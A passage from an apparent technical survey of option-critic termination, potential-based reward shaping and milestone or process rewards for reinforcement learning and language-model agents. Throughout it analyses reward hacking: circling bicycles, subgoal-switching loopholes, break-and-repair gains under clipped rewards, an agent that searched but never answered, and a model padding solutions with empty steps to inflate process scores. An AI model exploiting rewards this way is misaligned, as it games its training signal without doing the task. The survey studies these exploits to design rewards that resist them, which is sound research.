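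(1 − β) × Q(s, o) + β × V(s) = Q(s, o) − β × A(s, o)

where A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s) is the option's advantage. Raising β slightly changes the return by −A(s, o) times the increase, so training should raise β where the advantage is negative and lower it where the advantage is positive. Bacon and colleagues proved that this also holds for the return of the whole task, if each state counts according to how often and how soon the agent reaches it. Their result is called the termination gradient:

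change in β ∝ −A(s, o)

If the planner always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) is that highest value. The advantage is then 0 for the best option and negative for every other. The update can therefore only raise β or leave it unchanged, as Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?*.

Two options may be equally good in a corridor, but the critic's estimates of their values fluctuate, partly because the policies inside the options are still changing. Whenever the running option looks slightly worse, its termination probability β rises. When it looks better, its advantage is 0 and β stays the same. After enough visits the option ends almost every time, although switching gains nothing. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) also names noise in the value estimates as a cause of the collapse.

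Nothing in the task reward counteracts this drift. The planner loses no reward by ending an option, since it can immediately pick the same one again, but by continuing it may miss a better one. (If it sometimes picks at random, ending an option loses a little reward on average.) Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that, on Atari games, the termination rate quickly rose to 100% if they did nothing to prevent it.

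The other degenerate result, a single option that does everything, can come from how an agent trains its options. Only one option runs at a time, and according to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), only the best current option in a state gets updated, so one option eventually dominates the task. Language-model orchestrators can fail in a similar way, with one agent doing all the work.

The hierarchy disappears when every option lasts one step or when a single option runs for the whole task. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) note in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* that one-step options are essentially the same as actions, and that a single endless option is the same as an ordinary policy.

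### Forcing every option to end

Option-critic agents reach the goal faster when they have more options, which seems to suggest that longer subtasks help. Liu and Jing tested this explanation by forcing every option to end after one action.

The experiments used a version of Four Rooms with 103 possible starting cells. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The environment had five variants, which differed in how often a move slipped to a neighbouring cell or teleported the agent to a random one. Every condition had 350 training runs with different random seeds. For the main comparison, each trained agent was frozen and its expected number of steps to the goal was calculated exactly, so chance during testing did not affect the results.

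With a penalty of 1 per step, agents that had learned when to end their options needed 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps with one, two, four and eight options. With forced termination they needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. The differences between the two sets of agents are within the margin of error, and both needed about one-eighth as many steps with eight options as with one.

Liu and Jing did find a difference between the two kinds of agent under the original reward of 1 at the goal, measured in steps over the last 100 training episodes. With two options, agents with learned termination took 12% to 24% fewer steps, depending on the variant. With four options, learned termination made little difference, and with eight, agents that used it took 11% to 37% more steps. Versions with neural networks showed no consistent pattern.

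Liu and Jing also give a theoretical explanation. If the planner and the termination test use the same values, the rule that maximizes return ends the option at every step, so learning that rule adds nothing. If the planner gives extra credit to options it has rarely tried but the termination test does not, the test can stop the agent from exploring.

The example has two options. Option G gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while option B always gives 1/2. The agent starts by trying each twice. One time in 16, both tries of G give 0, so G's estimated value is 0 and B's is 1/2. The planner would eventually choose G again because it has so little data on it, but it can't choose until B ends. The termination test compares 1/2 with 0 and lets B continue, so the agent never returns to G and loses an average of 1/4 per step. An agent that ended its option after every step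 would try G again and correct the estimate, and its total loss would grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The same test can also help by stopping the agent from going back to an option that really is worse. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that learned termination is always harmful. The result fits the pattern in the experiments, since a planner with eight options has more to explore than a planner with two.

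### Policy necrosis

Using more options must help for some reason other than longer subtasks. Liu and Jing traced the benefit to a fault in the policies inside the options.

Each of these policies keeps a score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities. The original settings make the probabilities extremely sensitive to the scores and, together with the learning rate, multiply each update by 250. Suppose a state has four equally likely actions and the agent tries one that seems 0.008 better than expected. One update raises its probability from 25% to over 70%. If it seems 0.032 better, the probability goes above 99.9%. Early in training the critic's estimates contain almost no information, so which action becomes dominant is close to arbitrary. The agent then hardly ever tries the others, and further updates to the dominant action shrink to almost nothing.

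Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a state if its policy has locked onto an action that no optimal policy would take. They could check this in every cell because the grid is small enough to solve exactly. The table shows results for the variant in which half of all moves teleport the agent to a random cell, with a penalty of 1 per step.

| Options | Every option necrotic | Planner picks a necrotic option although a usable one exists | Expected steps |
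|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% of states | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The average option was necrotic in about 59% of states whether the agent had one option or eight. But with eight, all of them rarely failed in the same state. If the failures were independent, all eight would fail together in about 1.5% of states. The measured 3.9% is about what six independent options would give. The extra options serve as backups, but the planner often fails to pick the one that works.

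Liu and Jing then repaired the fault directly. They trained agents for 500 episodes under the original reward, then copied them. One copy continued training as before, while the other took a random action 10% of the time so that it could discover better actions. They tested both copies without the random actions. Averaged over the five variants, agents with one option needed 306.7 steps without the repair and 55.4 with it, and the repair helped in all 350 runs. Unrepaired agents with eight options needed 56.4 steps, about the same as repaired agents with one.

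With the repair in place, agents performed worse with more options. Those that explored throughout training under the step penalty needed 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight, probably because eight policies have to share the same amount of practice and the planner has to choose among them. The repair also worked in neural-network agents, including some with a much less sensitive conversion from scores to probabilities, so extreme settings can't be the whole explanation.

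### A fee for switching

Researchers had meanwhile been trying to make options last longer. Harb and colleagues subtracted a penalty, η, from the agent's reward whenever an option ended. They called it a *deliberation cost*, because choosing a new option takes more computation than continuing with the current one. In the planner's reward formula, it puts a negative weight on the number of subtasks, much like HAC's penalty for each subgoal. It therefore discourages padding but rewards the planner for merging subtasks.

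If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the fee costs an average of η × (1 − γκ) per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an option that ends after every action costs η per step, and one that continues 90% of the time costs about 0.11η. The termination update becomes

change in β ∝ −(A(s, o) + η)

With a switching fee of η, an option becomes less likely to end wherever its value is within η of the best. If the running option is worth 0.77 and the best is worth 0.80, the agent still switches with a fee of 0.01 but stays with a fee of 0.05. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 in their Atari experiments for the same reason. Harb and colleagues showed that this margin amounts to a fee that ignores future switches.

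The experiments used switching fees of up to 0.03 on four Atari games. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the options lasted a long time and ended at intersections, where the player has to choose a path. With a fee of 0.02 that ignored future switches, the score rose from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero and from 1,950 to 5,400 on Asterix.

The results were erratic, though. When the agent also took future fees into account, a fee of 0.005 gave a score of 0 on Hero. On Asterix, the score was 700 with a fee of 0.010 and 8,700 with 0.025. The effect of a fee depends on its size relative to the values of the options, and that ratio differs between games and changes during training.

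### When the fee is too high

The same formula shows how a fee can cause the opposite failure. If η is larger than the biggest gap in value between any two options, A(s, o) + η is positive everywhere, and training lowers β in every state until options stop ending. This can happen early in training on a task with rare rewards, because until the agent finds a reward, all its value estimates are close to 0 and even a small fee exceeds every gap. Once the current option no longer ends, the planner can't try the others, so they get no practice.

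Johnson and Weitzenfeld measured the transition on a simulated robot in a four-room maze. They gave it four options and varied the margin in the termination update from 0 to 0.1, with five runs at each value and a limit of about 500,000 training steps.

| Margin | Average option length | Path length | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 91,826 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 112,610 |
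| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 239,665 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 500,579 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 500,336 |

At a margin of 0.08, the average option lasted almost as long as the whole route. The route was 60% longer than with no margin, and training reached its limit before the agent converged.

In a milder example, *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated walking robots with two options and a penalty for switching between them. On standard tasks, the robots used one option to gain momentum at the start and never used it again, perhaps because a simple task needs only one option. When the path contained slippery blocks, they used both options, and only the robots with options learned to get past the blocks.

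Careful tuning can't fully solve the problem. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) argues that, with only one task, the best response to a switching penalty is to learn one option that solves the whole task and always choose it. That option can earn the full task reward with the fewest possible choices. It is therefore the optimum, and a moderate penalty avoids it only because training stops before reaching it.

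One solution is to train on more tasks than there are options. No option can then specialize in one task, so the best options cover the part of the route that several solutions share. Suppose an agent starts in one room and has four possible goals in the next. A useful option takes it through the doorway and ends where the routes diverge. Ending earlier requires an extra decision, and ending later sends the agent the wrong way for some goals. In a four-room test with several tasks, the learned options led to the entrances of rooms and made planning about as fast as two hand-designed options did.

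### A fee that depends on the alternatives

An agent that learns the fee by maximizing its own return will set it to zero, so this kind of learning can't replace tuning by the designer. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) proves this in one line, because the fee is only ever subtracted from the return and the return is therefore highest without it. The agent whose return the fee reduces must not set the fee, just as a planner should not judge its own subtasks.

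Ammoura and colleagues instead fit the penalty for ending an option to a separate target, the amount by which the running option beats the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. The best option therefore becomes less likely to end, and an option that has fallen behind can end without a penalty. They compared this with fixed penalties and with an earlier method whose penalty falls the longer an option lasts. The table gives averages over ten training runs in Four Rooms. Every agent always reached the goal.

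| Fee | Steps to the goal | Average option length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls with the option's duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value gap | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The penalty based on duration produced the longest options and by far the longest paths. It favors options that last longer, whether or not they make useful progress. The results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

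The value-gap penalty also helped when the task changed. In a pinball maze with a new goal, agents with this penalty succeeded in 52% of their first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty and 15% for the duration-based one. When the goal moves, the old option loses its value advantage over the others, so the penalty for leaving it falls.

### Choosing where options end

In the termination critic, a method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the policies inside the options still learn from the task reward, but the termination functions do not. Each termination function instead learns to make its option's final state predictable by minimizing the entropy of the final states. Entropy measures how widely those states are spread, and it is zero for an option that always ends at the same doorway.

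This is a kind of subtask reward, and it has trivial solutions of its own. If the method scored each starting state separately, an option could be perfectly predictable by ending immediately wherever it began. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore measure the spread of final states across all the states in which an option starts. The formula also gives the best possible score to an option that never ends, because it has no final states to spread out. Their agents did not learn this solution in practice, but the researchers had no general way to rule it out. The measure also doesn't depend on which state an option ends in, and training tends to settle on states that the option visits often, which may not be useful.

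"The Termination Critic" compared its method with a deliberation cost in a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved between eight locations every 20 episodes. Only the planner's value estimates depended on the goal's location, so the options had to be useful for several goals. The termination critic produced options that ended in small, distinct regions. With a deliberation cost, options tended to end either at every step or never. The termination critic also learned faster on average across the settings tested.

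### Whether longer options are worth having

Liu and Jing's proofs cover only termination rules that maximize return. A deliberation cost and a predictability objective both change what the termination function optimizes. Liu and Jing leave open whether either can help, but they call both "stopgaps" because neither removes the reason options shrink under the original objective.

Their experiments do more to weaken the case for a fee. If one-step options perform as well as longer ones, the collapse didn't hurt performance on this task, so a fee couldn't improve performance by preventing it. The earlier gains from fees could also have other causes. Harb and colleagues list scores for A3C, a standard method without options, that are higher than any of their own on Breakout and Hero but lower on Amidar and Asterix. The games began from different positions, so the comparison is rough. Ammoura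 and colleagues didn't test whether more exploration inside the options would have shortened the paths as much as their fee did.

Learned termination seems to have helped in Johnson and Weitzenfeld's maze, but probably not by producing longer subtasks. Agents with a margin of 0.01 converged after about 118,000 steps, compared with 173,000 when every option had to end after one action. In the researchers' other experiment, the agents that converged fastest had no margin, and their options lasted only 1.03 steps on average.

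Liu and Jing tested agents on one fixed goal at a time, so their results are weaker evidence about planning and about reuse for new goals. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested planning directly by using options to compute routes to every possible goal. Options from the termination critic made planning clearly faster than using single actions, while options trained with a deliberation cost helped only a little. An option that always ends after one action can't speed up planning, because it lets the planner look no further ahead than an ordinary action does.

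## Milestone rewards and potential-based shaping

A milestone reward is a reward for progress towards an intermediate result. If the designer fixes the milestones in advance, the agent can't invent trivial ones, but it may still find a way to be rewarded repeatedly for the same progress.

### Progress without a charge for retreat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent would rarely have reached the goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

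Suppose each lap takes the bicycle 10 metres nearer the goal and then 10 metres back, and each metre of progress adds 1 to the reward. The agent gets 10 per lap for as long as it stays upright. If each metre of retreat also subtracts 1, the total for each lap is zero.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a language model in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with rewards for reaching milestones. When only gains counted, the number of rewarded events per attempt roughly doubled, from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while success fell slightly, from 17% to 14%. When only losses counted, success stayed near 3%. Counting both gains and losses avoided both failures.

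### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its usual reward plus

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

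where γ is the discount factor. The theorem says that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards over a run of *T* steps, each with its usual discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

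Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum *telescopes* to its two ends. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a run that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded, because discounting shrinks the other term to 0. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so its total extra reward is the same whatever it does. A bicycle that circles earns as much extra reward as one that rides to the goal, so only their original rewards can differ.

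The published proof takes a different route. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. Let Q(s, a) be the best return an agent can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. With shaping, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

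Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another form safely, but has no general guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

### What the theorem assumes

The potential must depend only on the state, the agent must receive every change in it, and the potential must be 0 at the end. The formula must also use the same discount factor, γ, as the training, which is easy to miss. For example, if two neighbouring states have potentials 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, going up earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Coming back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it happens a step later, so the round trip earns nothing. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula, going up earns 1 and coming back still counts as −0.9, so each round trip earns 0.1.

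Zhang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to write a potential for simulated robot arms before training. The potential is a short program that lists the subtasks (such as "move to object" and "grasp object"), works out the current subtask from the state, and calculates the overall progress. The program doesn't change during training, so the robot cannot influence the milestones. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded almost every time, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15% of the time.

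Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding progress itself instead of the change in progress. Success rose at first and then fell, while the reward per attempt kept rising. They explain that some failed attempts earned a high reward. That explanation is plausible, since an arm that hovers at a progress of 0.9 for 500 steps earns 450 without finishing the task.

### When the agent chooses the milestones

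The theorem no longer applies if the agent picks its own subgoals and the potential depends on its choice. A natural potential is minus the distance to the current subgoal, much like the worker's reward in HIRO. In a simple example without discounting, an agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells and can name a new subgoal at any time.

The agent stands in cell 0 and names cell 1 as its subgoal. It steps there and earns 1 for closing the distance. It then names cell 0, steps back, and earns 1 again. By always naming the other cell, it earns 1 per step indefinitely. Every step makes real progress towards the current subgoal, and the agent reaches every subgoal it sets.

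The loophole exists because the potential drops each time the agent names a new subgoal, and nobody charges it for the drop. The repair is to define the potential on the state and the subgoal together, and to count changes in the subgoal as well as changes in position:

| Event | Cell | Subgoal | Potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Steps right | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
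| Names cell 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Steps left | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Names cell 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Each step still earns a reward of 1, but naming the next subgoal subtracts 1 from the reward, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. In the theorem's terms, the subgoal is now part of the state, and the sum telescopes again.

With this potential, the total is the distance to the first subgoal at the start minus the distance to the last subgoal at the end. The agent chooses both subgoals, so it can still exploit the total. While standing in cell 0, it could name cell 50 before rewards are counted, then switch to cell 0 once counting begins. The potential would rise from −50 to 0, and the agent would earn 50 without moving. The designer can prevent this by fixing the potential at 0 before the first choice, so that naming cell 50 gives a reward of −50.

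The potential at the end must be fixed too. Otherwise, an agent that runs out of time 5 cells short of its subgoal loses 5, and it can avoid the loss by naming its own cell just before the end. If the final potential is always 0, the agent gets the 5 back even though it missed the subgoal. This only returns what it lost when it named the subgoal, so the extra rewards add up to 0 in every run, wherever the agent stops.

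If a separate planner names the subgoals, its incentive to choose trivial ones disappears only if it receives both the movement rewards and the penalties for new subgoals. If it received only the movement rewards, it would alternate between two cells, as above. If it received only the penalties, it would name the worker's current position, which carries no penalty. The worker can safely receive the movement rewards alone, because it doesn't choose the subgoals.

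### Ties between failed attempts

This protection has a drawback for language models that learn from groups of attempts at the same task. If every attempt starts in the same state and the potential ends at 0, shaping adds the same amount to each attempt's discounted total. A group of failed attempts is still tied, so correct shaping can help only if the training method also assigns credit to individual steps.

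Designers can break the ties by letting the agent keep the potential it has built up when an attempt ends. The extra reward then becomes a bonus for partial completion, which carries the same risk as the ungated finish rate in the worked example at the start. An agent may do better by collecting partial credit than by trying to complete the whole task. The current systems for language-model agents also reward changes in a potential, but none meets all the theorem's conditions.

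### Files and tests as milestones

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to work on software. The agent searches a code repository, reads and edits files, and runs tests over dozens of turns. In the bug-fixing tasks, some tests fail at the start and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug, while many others already pass and should keep passing.

The system combines two potentials. The navigation potential measures how much of the relevant code the agent has found. A relevant file counts 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and the potential is the average over all relevant files. Each file keeps its highest score so far, so reading it again earns nothing. The other potential is based on the tests:

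test potential = share of failing tests fixed − 0.1 if any passing test broke − 0.5 × share of passing tests broken

Suppose four tests fail at the start and 200 pass. An edit that fixes two of the four but breaks one of the 200 raises the test potential to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0025 = 0.3975. Repairing the broken test adds another 0.1025. The fixed penalty of 0.1 makes sure that breaking one test still matters when hundreds of others pass.

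The agent's reward for an action is the change in 0.05 × navigation potential + 0.2 × test potential. Each action also receives a share of later changes, because a successful edit often depends on an earlier search. The share is 20% of each change, reduced by a further tenth for every turn in between. These rewards adjust a larger signal that depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

Running the tests after each edit would slow the agent down, so Cui and colleagues repeat its edits in a second copy of the repository and run the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added an average of about two seconds per attempt across 9,600 attempts.

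They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and tested it on two collections of real software problems. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average number of turns. GRPO is a standard method that compares attempts by their final outcome.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
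| SWE-MILE without either potential | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without tests | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

Each result comes from the best of several checkpoints, so they all probably overstate performance a little. Test results helped more than navigation, and the full system solved the most problems and took fewer turns than any other trained version.

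The agent can't choose these milestones. The relevant files come from a reference solution or from notes in the dataset, and the tests come with the task. If the agent tries to edit the protected test files, the system reverses the edit and penalizes the agent. Cui and colleagues argue that rewarding changes in potential also prevents reward hacking, since an agent that breaks something in order to repair it loses reward for the break before it gains any for the repair. They don't report how often agents tried this. An agent could still collect the whole navigation reward by opening every file in the repository, but only once, and the reward is small. The fall in the number of turns suggests that agents did not do this regularly.

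### A lower limit on gains than on losses

Cui and colleagues also train a larger model to write whole repositories from a specification. Each task has hundreds or thousands of tests, so if the potential were the fraction of tests passed, each test would add almost nothing. They instead set the potential to 0.1 times the number of tests passed. A single edit can change hundreds of results, so they limit, or *clip*, the credit an edit can gain to 3 tests and the credit it can lose to 6.

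Clipping means that the rewards no longer telescope. An agent that deletes a file needed by 60 tests loses credit for only 6. If it then restores the file in 20 edits that each bring back 3 tests, it gains credit for all 60. The repository is back where it started, but the agent has a net reward of 54 tests' worth, or 5.4 after weighting.

Cui and colleagues' training rule happens to protect against this because it gives the deletion only part of the credit for the repairs that follow. The deletion scores −0.6, and its share of later gains can never exceed 0.54, even if every later edit earns the maximum of 0.3. Its total credit is therefore always negative, so training discourages it. With an equal limit of 3 on losses, the deletion would score only −0.3, and a long series of repairs could make its credit positive. Giving earlier actions a larger share of later gains would also remove the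 protection.

The agent still has a milder incentive to split its work into smaller edits. If it makes 30 tests pass in one edit, that edit earns 0.3. If it does the same work in ten edits of three tests each, every edit earns 0.3, and the earlier ones also get a share of the later gains. However, the published results show no sign that splitting became the dominant behavior. On NL2Repo-Bench, a set of 104 such tasks, the trained agent took 90 turns on average, compared with 124 under GRPO, and scored 33.1, compared with 28.0.

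### How far training exploited a clipped reward

Chen and colleagues' method, DARS, handles tasks whose milestones depend on one another. For example, an agent might have to buy a lotion of a certain size and scent, below a certain price. The size and scent requirements depend on the product being a lotion, while the price requirement is separate. If the agent has met all four requirements and then switches to a body wash, it loses the credit for the product type and part of the credit for size and scent, but keeps the credit for the price.

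The potential is the average credit over all milestones. A milestone's credit is 1 if the agent has reached it and nothing it depends on is broken. If something it depends on is broken, the credit is e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the number of links to the nearest broken milestone. In the example, the potential drops from 1 to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4, or about 0.43. If the agent goes back to the lotion, the potential returns to 1.

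Most of the experiments clip each change in potential at 0.3 in either direction to keep these rewards similar in scale to the reward for success. Chen and colleagues point out that this creates a loophole. Suppose an agent has reached all three milestones in a chain and then breaks the first. The potential drops by 0.83, but the agent loses only 0.3. If it corrects the mistake in one step and reaches the milestone again in the next, the potential rises by 0.50 and then by 0.33. The agent earns 0.3 each time, so it returns to where it started with a net gain of 0.3.

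They then checked whether agents had learned to exploit this loophole during training. Using saved milestone records from three ALFWorld training runs, 57,600 attempts in all, they compared the clipped reward for each attempt with the reward it would have earned without clipping. Agents broke and then repaired a milestone in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts. This share rose from about 0.7% at the beginning of training to around 2% in the middle, then fell to between 1.0% and 1.6% at the end. On average, clipping took away slightly more reward than it added. So these agents did not learn to use the loophole, at least not within 150 training steps.

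On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model bought the right product less often with clipping (63.0% of tasks) than without it (67.7%). The figure was 65.9% with GiGPO, the method DARS builds on, which compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. On ALFWorld, where Chen and colleagues did clip the reward, the small model reached 96.9% with DARS and 86.9% with GiGPO. Each figure comes from a single training run.

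### An agent that searched and never answered

DARS lets the agent keep its final potential, and this caused a more serious failure in question answering, where an agent searches Wikipedia for facts and then answers. A question that requires two facts has three milestones, one for each fact and one for the answer. An agent that finds both facts but never answers keeps two-thirds of the potential.

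When Chen and colleagues used the milestone reward with nothing to encourage answering, accuracy peaked early in training and then collapsed. From training step 330, the agent made three searches for every test question and answered none of them correctly. They fixed this by adding a reward for a supported answer and penalties for an unsupported answer or no answer. An agent trained with these terms but without the milestone reward stopped searching. With both, the agent answered 41.6% of questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO.

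In DARS, the milestones come from another language model, which lists them after reading each finished attempt and marks where the agent reached, broke or repaired them. Fixed rules for each kind of task determine how the milestones depend on one another. The agent could still influence the list indirectly, because the annotating model sees what the agent wrote. In the mathematics tasks, the instructions guard against this by requiring the annotating model to use as few milestones as the problem needs and to take them from the problem and a reference solution, regardless of the steps the agent took.

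The annotator made major errors in 15% of the 54 annotations that reviewers checked, including giving credit for failed attempts. Most of the 54 were chosen because they were difficult. With an early version of the instructions, 12% of failed attempts in one sample received nearly the full potential. Stricter rules about which object counts and where it must end up reduced this to 2%.

### A potential that learns from the agent

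In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) use milestones to train agents that operate websites, a method they call MiRA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals for each task and later checks which ones the agent has reached.

The method turns these checks into a smooth measure of progress. Suppose a successful attempt takes nine steps and reaches the first two of its three subgoals at steps 2 and 4. Progress rises evenly to 0.33 at step 2, to 0.67 at step 4, and to 1 at step 9. Progress keeps rising until the attempt ends, even if the agent reaches the third subgoal earlier, so that the agent also gets some reward for the final steps. A neural network, the potential critic, learns to predict this measure from the page and the agent's earlier actions. During training, the agent receives its task reward plus a fraction of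 the change in predicted progress.

After this training, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters completed 43.0% of the 165 website tasks in WebArena-Lite. The same model completed about 13 fewer tasks (35.1%) with WebRL, an earlier method that also learns from its failures but uses no subgoals.

The subgoals are a useful but imperfect guide to whether an attempt succeeds. In a set of attempts that Wang and colleagues checked, 79% of those that reached every subgoal also completed the task, and about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal.

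The agent can't write the subgoals or decide whether it has reached them, but it does affect the potential, because the critic keeps learning from the agent's attempts. If a successful attempt includes a pointless detour between two subgoals, the measure counts each step of the detour as progress, and the critic may learn to reward it. The effect is limited because predicted progress can't exceed 1, however many steps the agent takes.

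Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't meet the classical conditions for shaping. The formula leaves out the discount factor, for example, so an agent could in principle gain a little by moving back and forth between pages with high and low potential. They also argue that the extra reward doesn't bias the agent, because a separate network that predicts success learns only from the task reward. This is a weaker guarantee than the shaping theorem provides, because the policy itself learns from the combined reward and the network supplies only part of the baseline.

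### When the best policy is unchanged but hard to find

Even shaping that meets every condition preserves only the best policy, and an agent may take a very long time to find it. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a result showing that a Q-learning agent that learns with shaping and starts with all its value estimates at zero behaves exactly like one that learns without shaping and starts with its estimates for each state set to that state's potential. They present this equivalence as the reason shaping speeds up learning. It also means that a bad potential gives the agent wrong initial estimates, which it has to correct through experience.

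In HIRO's Ant Push maze, for example, the ant has to take a detour around a block. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the target, the ant earns extra reward for walking into the block and loses some at the start of the detour. The detour is still the best policy, but the ant has to complete it at least once to learn this, and the extra reward makes it less likely to do so. A potential that is the same everywhere avoids this problem but doesn't help the ant find the detour.

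Too much weight on a good potential can also hurt performance. When Cui and colleagues increased the weights on their two potentials, the agent solved more problems up to a point and then fewer, with a steeper decline for the test potential. They suspect that strong rewards for immediate progress discourage exploration.

The timing of milestone rewards also affects learning. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied a grid world in which several agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can cross a beam safely only while a teammate of the right colour blocks it. Crossing a beam is essential but earns nothing by itself, and the agents learned slowly. They learned much faster when Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, using potential-based shaping to keep the best policy unchanged. When this reward was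 delayed by up to four steps, the agents learned less well with each step of delay, even though the number of rewards was the same.

This shaping worked because the designers knew that the beams were the obstacle. Molinghen and Lenaerts note that a good potential may be impossible to write without such knowledge. They also tested MASER and HAVEN, two methods that look for subgoals on their own, on a harder map with unrewarded beams. Neither did better than a standard method without subgoals, though both could complete the task when it had no unrewarded essential subgoals.

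## Reasoning models scored step by step

A language model that writes out a solution to a mathematics problem chooses how to divide it into steps. A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step, usually for correctness. If training adds up these scores, the first model earns reward for subtasks it chose, and it can earn more by writing more of them.

A single reasoning model plans and does the work, and a separate process reward model judges whatever steps the reasoning model writes. Milestone rewards, by contrast, rely on a list of required steps.

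Process reward models work well for picking the best of many finished solutions. Training a reasoning model on their scores is riskier, because it changes how the reasoning model writes its next solution.

### Padding under a summed score

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the scores for each step. Step scores ranged from 0 to 1, so six steps scoring 0.95 each earned more than a correct answer.

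Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH, a standard set of hard mathematics problems. Training with the correct-answer reward alone raised this to 30.6%. When the summed step scores were added to that reward, the model solved only 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and later passes made it worse.

In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Solve" and so on without doing any of them, and its first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. Those scored 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total, which reached 146. An honest ten-step solution could have scored at most 15.

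The high scores probably result from how Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model. They took sample solutions and had another model try eight times to finish the problem from each step. A step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step rarely makes a problem harder to finish, so it would usually pass this test.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the scores of a solution's K steps. The first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

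reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one loses reward. The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one:

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step up to the third from last;
- rₖ for the second-to-last step;
- 0 for the last step, which the correct-answer reward already covers.

These rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and add up to the score of the first step.

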